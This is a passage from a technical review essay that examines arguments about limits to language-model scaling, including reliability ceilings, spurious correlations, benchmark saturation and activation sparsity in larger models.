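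That conclusion doesn't follow, because Sharma and Kaplan present 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent. The exponent can be higher when the data have a simple structure, which they showed by training small networks to imitate the sum of two unrelated functions, one with three inputs and the other with six. The measured dimension was close to nine, but the exponent depended only on the six-input function, because a network can learn the two functions separately. By the same reasoning, the sum of ten unrelated six-input functions would have a d of about 60, so 4/d would be about 0.07, but the actual exponent would be about 0.67. It is not known whether language breaks up into separate parts like this.

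The value of d is also doubtful. Sharma and Kaplan got at least 90 by taking the last token from each of 10,000 different texts. When they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead, they got about 7. They concluded that one number may not describe language data well, and they trust their method only up to a d of about 20. The later studies found a d of around ten, which would imply an exponent of 0.4.

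Finally, the rule applies to the removable loss, but Succi and colleagues use it to support the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the total loss. They had just argued that a floor in the loss lowers those exponents. If the rule holds for language, it should be compared with the Chinchilla exponent of about 1/3.

Succi and colleagues add that rough data would make scaling even less effective. For a function that does not vary smoothly, they reduce the exponent to 4h/d, where h is 1 for a smooth function and about 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent fluid. They say they are not claiming a direct connection between turbulence and language models. They also see "no reason to doubt" Sharma and Kaplan's analysis, but the field as a whole is less confident. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* describes deriving the exponents from first principles as a central open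 problem.

Sharma and Kaplan predict that the largest model size at which the power law still holds grows exponentially with d, the dimension of the data, and their experiments with small networks roughly agreed. If d really is large, progress would be slow but also unusually long-lasting and easy to forecast.

### Whether fat tails explain the small exponents

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the results through a nonlinear function, which changes the shape of a bell-shaped distribution. Coveney and Succi argue that this change allows the network to learn but also exposes it to fat tails.

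The first half of this is uncontroversial, but a distribution can differ from a bell curve without having fat tails, as they acknowledge in an appendix. Their example uses the function tanh, whose outputs cluster around zero when the weights are small and form two humps near −1 and 1 when the weights are large. These outputs can't have a fat tail because they always lie between −1 and 1. Most transformers use ReLU or a smoother variant of it, and Coveney and Succi think these functions help prevent long tails.

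They also try to show how many more samples fat tails would require. They take a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a distribution with very fat tails, and cut it off at −100 and 100. They then compare its ordinary standard deviation with a version based on fourth powers, which gives more weight to extreme values. They report that the second is 100 times the first, so that reaching the accuracy of a bell curve would take 10,000 times as many samples. But their calculation leaves out a fourth root that is in their own definition. With the root restored, the ratio is about 2.7, compared with 1.3 for a bell curve.

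Even the figure of 10,000 would not explain a small exponent, because it only multiplies the number of samples by a constant. The error still falls as 1/√n, an exponent of 0.5. Simple averaging would have an exponent of 0.1 only if the variance were infinite and the chance of a value larger than x fell about as fast as 1/x^1.1. Coveney and Succi don't show that language models' errors behave this way. They call the balance between learning and accumulating errors "highly detail-dependent", and their account is best read as a hypothesis that measurements of the models' errors could test.

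### Whether accidental correlations outgrow real ones

The claim that large datasets fill up with accidental correlations, which Coveney and Succi rely on, comes from Calude and Longo's *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016). That paper argues against the idea that, with enough data, correlations can replace scientific theories. It supports the claim with Ramsey theory and a counting argument from algorithmic information theory. Calude and Longo also use ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. It implies that a system governed by fixed laws will almost certainly return close to an earlier state, but the average wait grows exponentially with the number of variables. They conclude that past patterns alone are a poor guide to the future of a complicated system, but Coveney and Succi don't rely on this second argument.

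Ramsey theory is the study of patterns that any large enough collection must contain. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. To see why, suppose one of them is Ann. She either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, and two of those three know each other, then those two and Ann all know one another. If no two of the three know each other, they are three strangers. The same reasoning works if three of the others are strangers to Ann. Similarly, any string of nine zeros and ones has the same digit at three evenly spaced positions. More general theorems guarantee patterns of any chosen size in any large enough dataset, including one produced by tossing coins.

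In their counting argument, Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. A string with regularities can be compressed. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^((1−a)n) descriptions short enough to compress one by a fraction a, so less than 2^(−an) of the strings can be compressed that much. They set a at 0.136, based on the website How-To Geek's test of file-compression programs, and find that fewer than one in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 bits can be compressed by that fraction. Coveney and Succi repeat the calculation for 1,024 bits and call the result, about 10⁻³⁹, the ratio of true to spurious correlations.

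The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support that description. The calculation counts strings, not correlations, and it treats every possible string as equally likely, although people don't write at random. Kimi-K2-Base, with a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, could compress its test text to about 8 percent of the original size, so that text belongs to the tiny minority of strings that are compressible. Almost all possible strings would be random even if all human writing were full of genuine regularities.

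The patterns that Ramsey theory guarantees are also small compared with the data. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), which restates the result informally, calls the required amount of data "huge". Calude and Longo cite a conjecture that fewer than 2^(k²) binary digits are enough to guarantee k evenly spaced digits that are all equal. By that estimate, ten trillion digits are enough to guarantee six such digits, but not seven.

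*Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (2017) calculates how many patterns size alone would produce. It uses Goodman's formula, which gives the minimum number of trios like those in the party example, and applies it to voting records from the US Congress in 1984. Among 100 people there are 161,700 trios, and at least 39,200 must be all acquaintances or all strangers. If coin tosses decided who knew whom, the expected number would be about 40,400. A count far above that would be evidence of real structure.

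The usual protection against accidental correlations is to test on held-out data, which the model did not see in training. Suppose an analyst searches a million random variables for the one that best matches a random target. With 1,000 cases, the best match will have a correlation of about 0.15 by chance. On 1,000 new cases, that correlation will probably be close to zero. More data also weakens accidental correlations. With a million cases, the best match would have a correlation of only about 0.005. The number of candidate variables would have to grow exponentially with the number of cases for accidental correlations to stay equally strong.

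The scaling curves already include this kind of test. Forethought notes that the 2020 graphs show test loss, which is the loss on new text. If accidental correlations were overwhelming the genuine ones, this loss should have risen as the training data grew, but it fell.

Coveney and Succi dismiss held-out testing as of "distinctly limited value" because, they say, it probably rewards memorisation. That would be a serious problem if the test text also appeared in the training data. Otherwise, memorising coincidences in the training data doesn't help a model predict new text. Their stronger objection is that held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data. A model might learn that confident writing is usually correct, pass every test on similar text, and then fail on a website full of confident but false claims. The correlation between confidence and correctness is real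 in the training data but doesn't hold on that website. Such correlations are an important source of unreliability, but Calude and Longo's theorems are not about them, and a larger dataset does not by itself make them more common.

Calude and Longo's conclusion is more modest than the claims others have based on it. They say they are not criticising data science as such, and they point to many successful uses of it. Coveney and Highfield (2026), in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, repeat the stronger claim that adding data lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. Yet their list of research for the next three years includes determining more quantitatively how much spurious correlations matter, so the central quantity in this part of the argument is still unknown.

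### A wall that has not appeared

Coveney and Succi use "wall" to mean a change in the sign of the exponent, after which more resources make the results worse. They illustrate it with a computer estimating the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate until they are about a thousandth apart, in their single-precision example. Moving them any closer makes the estimate worse because rounding errors dominate.

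They don't claim that this has happened to language models. They describe the exponents as "wall-free, for now" and consider the debate about a wall marginal compared with cost. They also say that "degenerative AI", their term for the decline of models that accumulate errors by learning from machine-made data, is avoidable. Despite its title, their paper is mainly about diminishing returns.

There is little published criticism of the paper. In a forum thread titled *The wall confronting large language models*, one reader objected that the wall rests only on an analogy with derivatives, and another found nothing new behind the equations. Both comments are informal, but the first is correct. The rounding example shows that a sign change is possible in numerical work, but it gives no estimate of where one would occur in a language model.

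Coveney and Highfield worry more specifically that rounding limits what a model can learn. Single-precision arithmetic can represent only about four billion distinct numbers, fewer than the parameters of many models, so many parameters must share a value. Coveney and Highfield believe this makes parameters redundant. But two parameters with the same value have different effects if they connect different parts of the network. Coveney and Highfield's article also isn't independent support for the original argument, because Coveney co-wrote both and Succi edited the second for the journal.

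### From loss to mistakes

Coveney and Succi treat the loss as a measure of error and draw conclusions from it about reliability in science. Loss and error are sometimes closely related. When Sharma and Kaplan trained image classifiers of different sizes, the share of misclassified images fell as the models grew, with nearly the same exponent as the loss. They left open how far this holds for other tasks.

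A small change in a language model's loss can accompany a large change in its performance. Halving Chinchilla's removable loss would lower its loss by about 0.08 nats per token, or 80 nats over a 1,000-token answer. Suppose a tenth of that reduction fell on the ten tokens that decide whether the answer is right. The loss on each would fall by 0.8 nats, enough to raise its probability from 40 percent to almost 90 percent. The chance of getting all ten right would rise from about one in 10,000 to nearly one in three. If the reduction fell on other tokens instead, the answer might be no better, and we can't tell from a scaling exponent which would happen.

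*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that larger models also "fail more confidently", which is closer to what users care about. Testing this requires counts of right and wrong answers and the model's confidence in each, which a curve of average loss cannot provide.

A system's reliability also depends on the software around the model. Coveney and Succi doubt that agents built from language models will escape the limits of their components, but they see promise in having a model propose ideas and other software evaluate them. Suppose a model solves a problem on only 1 percent of attempts and a checker never makes mistakes. If the attempts are independent, about 460 of them give a 99 percent chance of at least one correct solution, which the checker will find. Machine-checked proofs, including some of the main AI results of 2026, benefit from this kind of checking. Where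 no such checker exists, users depend much more on the model being right the first time.

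## The case that the task sets the limit

A model of any size can be wrong because its input doesn't settle the answer. If someone asks for a letter to be translated for an aunt but doesn't say which language she reads, a larger model may guess better, but it can't know. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Subhabrata Majumdar of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore builds on this point a theory in which scaling moves a model towards a limit set by the task. For some tasks that limit is perfect reliability, and for others it is far lower.

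### The reliability ceiling

The theory measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify something. If a task has 1,024 equally likely outputs, each question can halve the list, so finding the right one takes 10 questions, or 10 bits. Suppose that reading the input rules out all but four outputs. Two bits of uncertainty remain, so the input has supplied 8 bits of information about the output. That amount is the mutual information between the input X and the output Y, written I(X;Y). The reliability ceiling is the share of the original uncertainty that the input resolves:

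R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here it is 8/10, or 0.8.

No model can exceed the ceiling, because processing an input can't add information about the answer. A model computes its internal state from the input, perhaps also using random numbers unrelated to the answer. Someone who already has the input therefore learns nothing more about the answer by also seeing the state. The input and state together hold 8 bits about the answer, so the state alone can't hold more. The same reasoning applies to the step from the state to the output. This standard result, called the data processing inequality, holds for models of any size or design.

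Tasks with the same ceiling can have very different maximum accuracies. If the input leaves four equally likely outputs, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, the ceiling is 0.8, and the best guess is right 25 percent of the time. If the input instead makes one output 86 percent likely and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023, about 2 bits also remain and the ceiling is still 0.8, but the best guess is right 86 percent of the time. Mutual information also doesn't require correct answers. If a model always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, its answers still carry full information about the truth.

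The proof also has a problem with facts that a model learns in training. It assumes that, once the prompt is given, the model's state is independent of any relevant information the prompt leaves out. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as such information, and so gives factual questions a ceiling below 1. But a fact like the capital of Mongolia doesn't change, and a model can store it in its parameters. If the fact counts as fixed, the question determines the answer and the ceiling is 1. If it counts as missing information, the model's state depends on it through the training data, and the assumption fails. Either way, a larger model can improve by storing more facts. The ceiling matters for facts that training could not have supplied, such as the result of a patient's blood test this morning.

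### What more context can close

Majumdar divides the gap below a perfect score into two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable gap, δ_r, comes from missing information that someone could give the model. The subjective gap, δ_u, comes from questions with no fixed answer, such as matters of taste. The three cases below use invented numbers.

| | Proof | Factual question | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|
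| Uncertainty before the prompt | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Left after reading the prompt | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Left after all relevant context | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ceiling with the prompt alone | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ceiling with all relevant context | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The proof has a ceiling of 1 only if all valid proofs count as the same output, since mathematicians can write up one argument in many ways. A task with a ceiling of 1 can still be hard. A conjecture's statement determines whether a proof exists, but finding one may take more computation than anyone has.

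The two gaps are harder to separate than the formula makes them look. Majumdar treats a user's style preferences as information someone could supply, but a reader's aesthetic judgement as something nobody can specify. If a poem is for one known reader, asking that reader a few questions would probably close much of the gap.

### When many outputs are acceptable

R* measures how well a model could match one particular output, such as the poem that a particular person wrote. Most users don't need an exact match. If any of the four remaining outputs in the first example is acceptable, a model can succeed every time despite a ceiling of 0.8.

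Majumdar allows for this in a separate bound on how often a model must fail. Suppose that at most k of the possible reference outputs are close enough to any one answer for that answer to count as correct. Then

failure rate ≥ (H(Y) − log 2k) / (L log V) − R*

where L is the number of tokens in the output and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the most information that an output of that length could hold. If that is also 10 bits, the bound for the first example is 10 percent when only an exact match counts, though the true failure rate is at least 75 percent. When k is 2, the bound falls to zero.

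The bound is rarely useful for ordinary prose. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 nats per token, while a uniformly random choice from 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 10.8 nats. The first term is therefore at most about 0.18, so the bound is positive only for tasks with a ceiling below that.

Disagreement over which outputs are acceptable is a more serious limit. Majumdar proves that if acceptability depends on who is evaluating, no fixed checker that sees only the prompt and the output can always be right. For example, many different poems might please a reader, but the prompt may not reveal which ones.

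Scoring against a single reference also makes comparisons between models noisier. Majumdar proves that when many outputs are legitimate, the model rankings from two runs of such a test with freshly drawn references won't be perfectly correlated, and concludes that rankings are unstable at practical test sizes. But the proof doesn't show how large the effect is. With 1,000 questions and a 25 percent match rate, the standard error of a score is about 1.4 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar models but not to hide a large difference.

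### How output tokens depend on one another

An early mistake in a model's output becomes part of the input for everything after it. Majumdar uses a table called the dependency kernel to describe how far a mistake can reach. The table has a row and a column for each position in the output, and each entry is the mutual information between the tokens at two positions, given the prompt and all the other tokens.

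In code, most of the large entries should lie near the diagonal, because brackets and data types mainly constrain nearby tokens. Rhyme and tone connect distant words in a poem, so its large entries should be spread across the table. A mistake in code should therefore mostly affect the code around it, where an automatic checker can catch it, while a mistake in a poem can spoil everything that follows. This would explain why forcing a model to follow a formal grammar helps with database queries but not with stories.

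The proof doesn't establish this contrast. It shows that dependence between tokens makes the chance of a good output fall *at most* exponentially with length for code and *at least* exponentially for poems, so both could fall at the same rate. An earlier version of the paper, Majumdar's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), included an example with 1,000 tokens and a 1 percent error rate per step, in which the exponent was three times as large for the poem, but the later version omits the example.

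The evidence for the two patterns is also thin. Majumdar measured the mutual information between positions in 500 samples from each of five datasets. In code and arithmetic, it was concentrated between nearby positions or within blocks, while in news summaries and stories it was weaker and more spread out. But the samples were at most 32 tokens long, which is one or two sentences and too short to contain a story's plot. The measurement also includes indirect links between tokens, which the definition of the kernel excludes.

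### The scarcer resource

Majumdar derives a scaling law from the average of these tables over all the tasks in the training data:

L(N, D) = H(Y|X) + max(A/N^α, B/D^β)

Majumdar's law counts only the larger of the two penalties, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds them. Under the Chinchilla formula, unlimited parameters would have lowered Gopher's loss by 0.05. Under Majumdar's law, with the same constants, they would have made no difference, because Gopher's data penalty was the larger one.

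The derivation ranks the patterns in text from most to least common. A model learns as many of them as it has room for or as its training data allows, whichever is fewer, and the removable loss comes from the patterns it doesn't learn. If the data is enough to learn only 1,000 patterns, a model with room for a million will do no better than one with room for 1,000.

The exponents depend on how fast the patterns become rarer (ν), how fast they become less useful for prediction (μ), and how inefficiently the model's design uses its parameters (c):

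α = (μ − 1) / (c(ν + 1)), β = (μ − 1) / ν

The corrected Chinchilla exponents have a ratio α/β of about 0.95, which Majumdar considers consistent with c near 1 and a moderately large ν. But if c is 1, ν would have to be about 19, meaning that a pattern would become about half a million times rarer each time its rank doubled. This estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the exponents, since a ratio of 0.8 would lower ν to 4. If c is 2, which Majumdar suggests as a naive estimate for transformers, the ratio could not exceed 0.5. The match with Chinchilla is therefore weak support for the theory.

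The derivation also has a gap, because a table with one row per token position has no more independent patterns than positions, but the power laws require the number of patterns to keep growing with the model and its data. Majumdar doesn't test the law on training runs either. When a developer balances parameters and data, the sum and the maximum differ by at most a factor of two, which adjusting the constants can offset, so testing which formula is better would require deliberately unbalanced runs.

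### The benchmark comparison

Majumdar also looked for signs of ceilings in the scores of existing models. The method comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) of when benchmarks, or standard tests, stop distinguishing the best models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio r, then computed a saturation index, exp(−r²), which is near 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. The index was at least 0.7, which they call high, for 29 of their 60 benchmarks.

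Majumdar took their data on code, mathematics and question answering, added seven writing benchmarks, and plotted the best score on each benchmark against its saturation index. The figure in the earlier version of the paper covers 29 benchmarks. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, and most had top scores well below the maximum. Among the question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, which contain more ambiguous questions, were saturated well below a perfect score, while SimpleQA had a high top score and was less saturated.

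The theory predicts this pattern, but several other things could also produce it. Akhtar and colleagues use the term stagnation for models clustering at a low score, and warn that new kinds of model may end it. They also point out that faulty tests can reject correct answers and that many leaderboards leave out recent models. Across their 60 benchmarks, they found no meaningful difference in saturation between open-ended and multiple-choice tests. They designed the index for scores that resemble accuracy, and say that scores from judges need a different estimate of error. A rating of 80 out of 100 for a story doesn't mean that the prompt resolved 80 percent of the uncertainty about the story.

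The index also depends heavily on how it treats the size of a test. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions is treated as having 100. If the best model scores 90 percent on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88 percent, the index is 0.82, which is high. With the full 10,000 questions, the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to full test sizes, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category. Majumdar's comparison is at most suggestive, since it doesn't measure the entropy of any task.

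### How far models are from the limit

Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) say in *Know Your Limits* that it is currently computationally infeasible to estimate the entropy of language accurately with ordinary next-token models. The extrapolated floor on loss in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* is also uncertain. For web text from August 2026, it lies between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte. The best open model had a loss of 0.334, so the share of its loss that could still be removed ranges from almost nothing to 22 percent.

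OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The later model has closed about three-fifths of the gap between GPT-3.5's loss and the floor, the lowest achievable loss, if the floor is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.3. OpenAI doesn't know the floor, but expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it.

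A model whose loss at predicting text is close to the lowest possible may also still have plenty of room to improve at a task. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5, so a model can become much more capable without predicting text any better. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, which is below o1.

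### What retrieval and tools change

Majumdar proves that more context never lowers the ceiling and can raise it by at most the resolvable gap. For the factual question above, a document that supplies the remaining 2 bits raises the ceiling from 0.8 to 1. A search system, a company database or a question to the user can also supply that information. The theorem covers only what the context makes possible, so a model that misreads the document can still answer wrongly.

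Majumdar also lists calculators and code interpreters among the tools that raise the ceiling, but by the same theorem they often don't. Two numbers determine their product, so a calculator adds no information about the answer. It helps because the model might have multiplied wrongly. Step-by-step reasoning can likewise improve answers without adding outside information.

Entropy measures whether the input determines an answer, not how much work it takes to find one. When a request is ambiguous, the missing information may well be the main obstacle, and a larger model can't supply it. In a hard proof or a long calculation, the input does determine the answer, so perfect accuracy is possible and reliability depends on how well the model uses that input.

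## Whether larger models are sparser inside, and whether that is a weakness

Researchers use "sparse" to mean four different things, and not all of them increase with model size. Critics of scaling worry that internal activity becomes sparser as models grow, so that each answer depends on fewer internal values.

Data are sparse when examples lie far apart in a large space. As explained earlier, making a model wider doesn't make the data sparse. Developers also tend to train larger models on more text, which fills the space more densely.

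Features are sparse when each one is active on few inputs. A larger model can represent rarer features, so its average feature is probably active less often, even though a given feature, such as "someone has mentioned a dog", applies to the same texts in any model. This kind of sparsity is a natural result of size, and it helps superposition work.

Activations are sparse when many of a model's internal values are zero or can be set to zero without harm. Developers rarely aim for sparsity in modern models. Researchers find it by measuring, and the result depends on how they measure.

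Finally, mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. A layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, because its router picks 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. This sparsity is a design choice, since a dense model of the same size uses all its parameters for every token.

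The critics' worry is mainly about activations.

### How many values a model can do without

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which expands a token's vector into a longer list of intermediate values and then compresses it again. A ReLU would make many of these values exactly zero, but most modern models use smoother functions that leave them small. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore removed small values and measured the effect on accuracy.

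Their rule keeps the largest values until their absolute sizes add up to a chosen fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. If the values are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 and p is 0.9, it keeps the first three and zeroes the other two, for a sparsity of 40 percent. They applied the rule in every layer, varied p, and averaged accuracy over nine standard tasks. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy.

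Here are the results for the intermediate values of the Gemma 3 models. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Parameters | Intermediate values per layer | Critical sparsity | Values still needed per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6,912 | 50% | about 3,400 |
| 4 billion | 10,240 | 59% | about 4,200 |
| 12 billion | 15,360 | 69% | about 4,700 |
| 27 billion | 21,504 | 74% | about 5,600 |

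The larger models need a smaller share of their values but a larger number of them. The largest also has 62 layers, compared with 26 in the smallest, so it needs nearly four times as many values in total. The simplest version of the worry, that a larger model's answers depend on fewer values, is wrong for this family.

The trend also has exceptions. In the Qwen2.5 family, critical sparsity was 71 percent at 3 billion parameters, 61 percent at 7 billion, 72 percent at 14 billion and 66 percent at 32 billion. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this to uneven changes in the models' shape. For example, the 7-billion model has fewer layers than the 3-billion one. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, also changed critical sparsity, raising it from 74 to 84 percent in the largest Gemma model but lowering it from 71 to 60 percent in the 3-billion Qwen model.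 Critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks as well.

A model can keep 99 percent of its accuracy while changing many more than 1 percent of its answers. If it originally gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, it passes the test by still getting 693 right, even if it loses 50 correct answers and gains 43 others. Critical sparsity therefore shows how much activity a model needs for its average score, but it shows little about the model's consistency.

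### Effective rank

Szatkowski and colleagues also measured how many directions the activations use, without setting anything to zero. Write the activations for many tokens as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values show how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is

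effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, and a single nonzero share gives 1. For shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum in the exponent is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94, so the effective rank is e^0.94, or about 2.6 out of 4.

In the Gemma and Llama families, the effective rank divided by the number of coordinates fell as models grew. As with critical sparsity, the share can fall while the number rises. For example, going from 500 directions out of 1,000 to 1,000 out of 4,000 halves the share but doubles the number. The effective rank also can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch, so short batches would make wide models look more redundant than they are. It is also an imperfect guide to how much zeroing a model tolerates. The gate values, which control how much of each intermediate value passes through, had an effective rank similar to that of the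 intermediate values but tolerated much less zeroing.

### Harder and less familiar inputs

Sparsity also varies between inputs to the same model. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied the vector that the last layer produces at the end of a prompt, just before the model answers. Their main measure squares every coordinate and takes the share of the total that lies in the largest 5 or 10 percent of them. They made inputs harder in four ways:

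- mathematics problems with increasing difficulty ratings
- multiple-choice questions with 10, 15 or 20 options
- passages that contradict what the model learned in training, compared with truthful versions
- reasoning questions with 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background text

In all four, harder inputs produced more concentrated vectors. With contradictory passages, the result held in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

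The pattern is clear in averages but weak for individual problems. Across the five difficulty levels of one mathematics test, the correlation between level and average concentration was above 0.89 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Across individual problems in a larger collection, the correlation was 0.13 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.27 for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so difficulty accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in the first and 7 percent in the second. In the eighth layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the relationship reversed.

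Some of these tests are better controlled than others. Adding options leaves the question unchanged but lengthens the prompt, and longer prompts went with more concentrated vectors in the background-text test. The contradictory passages are a cleaner comparison because they differ from the truthful ones by only a few words. They raised the share in the top 5 percent of coordinates by about 6 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter model. In another test, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share was 57 percent with a related true sentence before the question, 60 percent with a false one and 76 percent with a single stray word, so odd form seems to matter more than false content.

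Jin and colleagues suggest that training first concentrates activity on a few useful coordinates, then spreads it out again for inputs the model has mastered, while activity for unfamiliar inputs stays concentrated. To test this, they trained small transformers on artificial facts linked by logical rules. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, the share of activity in the top 5 percent of coordinates rose from about 27.5 percent to 32 percent, then fell back to 28 percent while accuracy stayed near 75 percent.

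This evidence only weakly supports the explanation. Partway through training, the share was 29.6 percent for memorised facts and 30.1 percent for the hardest test, and the smaller models showed no clear difference. The hardest test was also the most ambiguous, since several answers often fitted the rules, so the extra concentration may reflect that ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity. The model started and finished training with a share of roughly 28 percent, about the same as a vector of random numbers from a bell curve, so an evenly spread vector doesn't prove mastery. Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that attributes the first phase to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks parameters, but their experiment didn't use it.

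In the same experiment, more concentration went with worse answers when the input changed but with better answers when the model grew, so differences in sparsity between inputs and between models need separate treatment. On memorised facts, the smallest transformer had a share of 26 percent and got 64 percent right, while the largest had a share of about 30 percent and got 81 percent right.

### Spreading texts apart

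*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that sparsity is harmless. Li, Li and colleagues measured dispersion, the average cosine distance between a model's final-layer vectors for different texts. The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Across 100,000 passages, the vectors were further apart for passages that a model predicted well than for those it predicted badly. They were also further apart for questions that models answered correctly than for those they got wrong.

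But dispersion compares different vectors, while Jin and colleagues' measure describes the inside of one. Take a model with four coordinates that reads four texts:

| | Each text uses its own coordinate | All texts use the same coordinate | All texts use every coordinate equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the largest coordinate | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Average distance between texts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
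| Effective rank of the four vectors | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first two cases are equally sparse, but only the first lets the model tell the texts apart. High concentration is therefore a problem if every input uses the same few coordinates, but may be an advantage if different inputs use different ones.

Li and colleagues also tested whether dispersion improves predictions. They trained GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) with an extra term that pushed its vectors apart. In one comparison after 1,000 training steps, the loss on Wikipedia text was about 0.03 nats lower than without the term. When the training text also included Python code, the gain on Wikipedia was about 0.08 nats. Dispersion can therefore improve predictions, at least early in training, but the experiment doesn't show that the gain lasts.

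Geometry is a less dependable guide when models differ in training. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters and measured the effective rank of the output matrix, which scores the tokens. Models with nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40 to 80 percent of the maximum. Batch size (the number of examples per update) and weight decay strongly influenced the rank, so differences between companies' models may reflect training settings rather than size.

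Kulkarni and colleagues found that a concentrated model can be fragile in a way that its loss doesn't reveal. Some of their 4-million-parameter models had a good loss but a very low effective rank, and their loss became much worse after quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits to save memory. In the 75-million-parameter models, however, the link between rank and damage from quantization was inconsistent, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would reappear in models a thousand times larger.

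### Whether late layers stay aligned with the output

A model could also separate its vectors for different texts along directions that have little to do with the next word. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) tested for this in seven Pythia models and three others. It checked whether the distances between a layer's vectors match the directions used by the output matrix more closely than they match random sets of directions.

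Models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost this alignment in their late layers during training, even as their loss kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more (about 1 billion parameters and up in the Pythia family) kept it. In the small models, a few dominant directions had drifted away from the output and masked the useful structure. Removing those directions restored the alignment.

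Relying on the exact threshold would be unwise. Xu rewrote the paper in November as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and its main text no longer makes the claim about model size.

### Specialisation or fragility

Sparsity could reflect specialisation, where a larger model has more parts and uses only those that suit the input, or fragility, where the answer depends on a few values with no backup. Specialisation better explains the differences between models, because larger models need more values in total and also answer more accurately. Across inputs, high concentration is a weak warning sign that the answer may be wrong. None of these experiments shows that larger models make more mistakes because they are sparser.

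To tell whether sparsity is a weakness or specialisation, researchers would have to vary it while holding size, data and loss fixed. They could train several copies of a model at each of a few sizes, use an extra training term to make some copies sparser, and compare copies at equal loss. They would then test every copy on unfamiliar and reworded questions, and with small random changes to its activations. If sparsity is a weakness, the sparser copies should do worse, and the gap should widen with size if growth makes the weakness more serious. If it is specialisation, the sparser copies should do about as well as the others, and different topics should use different activation values.

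A test that takes less compute could use existing models. Researchers would choose p on familiar text so that almost no answers change, apply the same p to unfamiliar text, and count how many individual answers change at each model size. Szatkowski and colleagues warn that a threshold set on one dataset may not carry over to another.

### Reading features out of a sparse model

Sparse autoencoders rely on sparse features rather than sparse activations. They can rebuild a model's vector from a short list of features only if few features are active at once. Being able to set most of a layer's values to zero doesn't guarantee that few features are active, because a feature's direction usually involves many values.

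Autoencoders need many more parameters when the model they are trained on is larger. A standard autoencoder has one direction for reading each feature and another for writing it back. The largest Gemma model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so an autoencoder with a million features would need about 10.8 billion parameters for a single layer. At the smallest Gemma model's width, it would need 2.3 billion.

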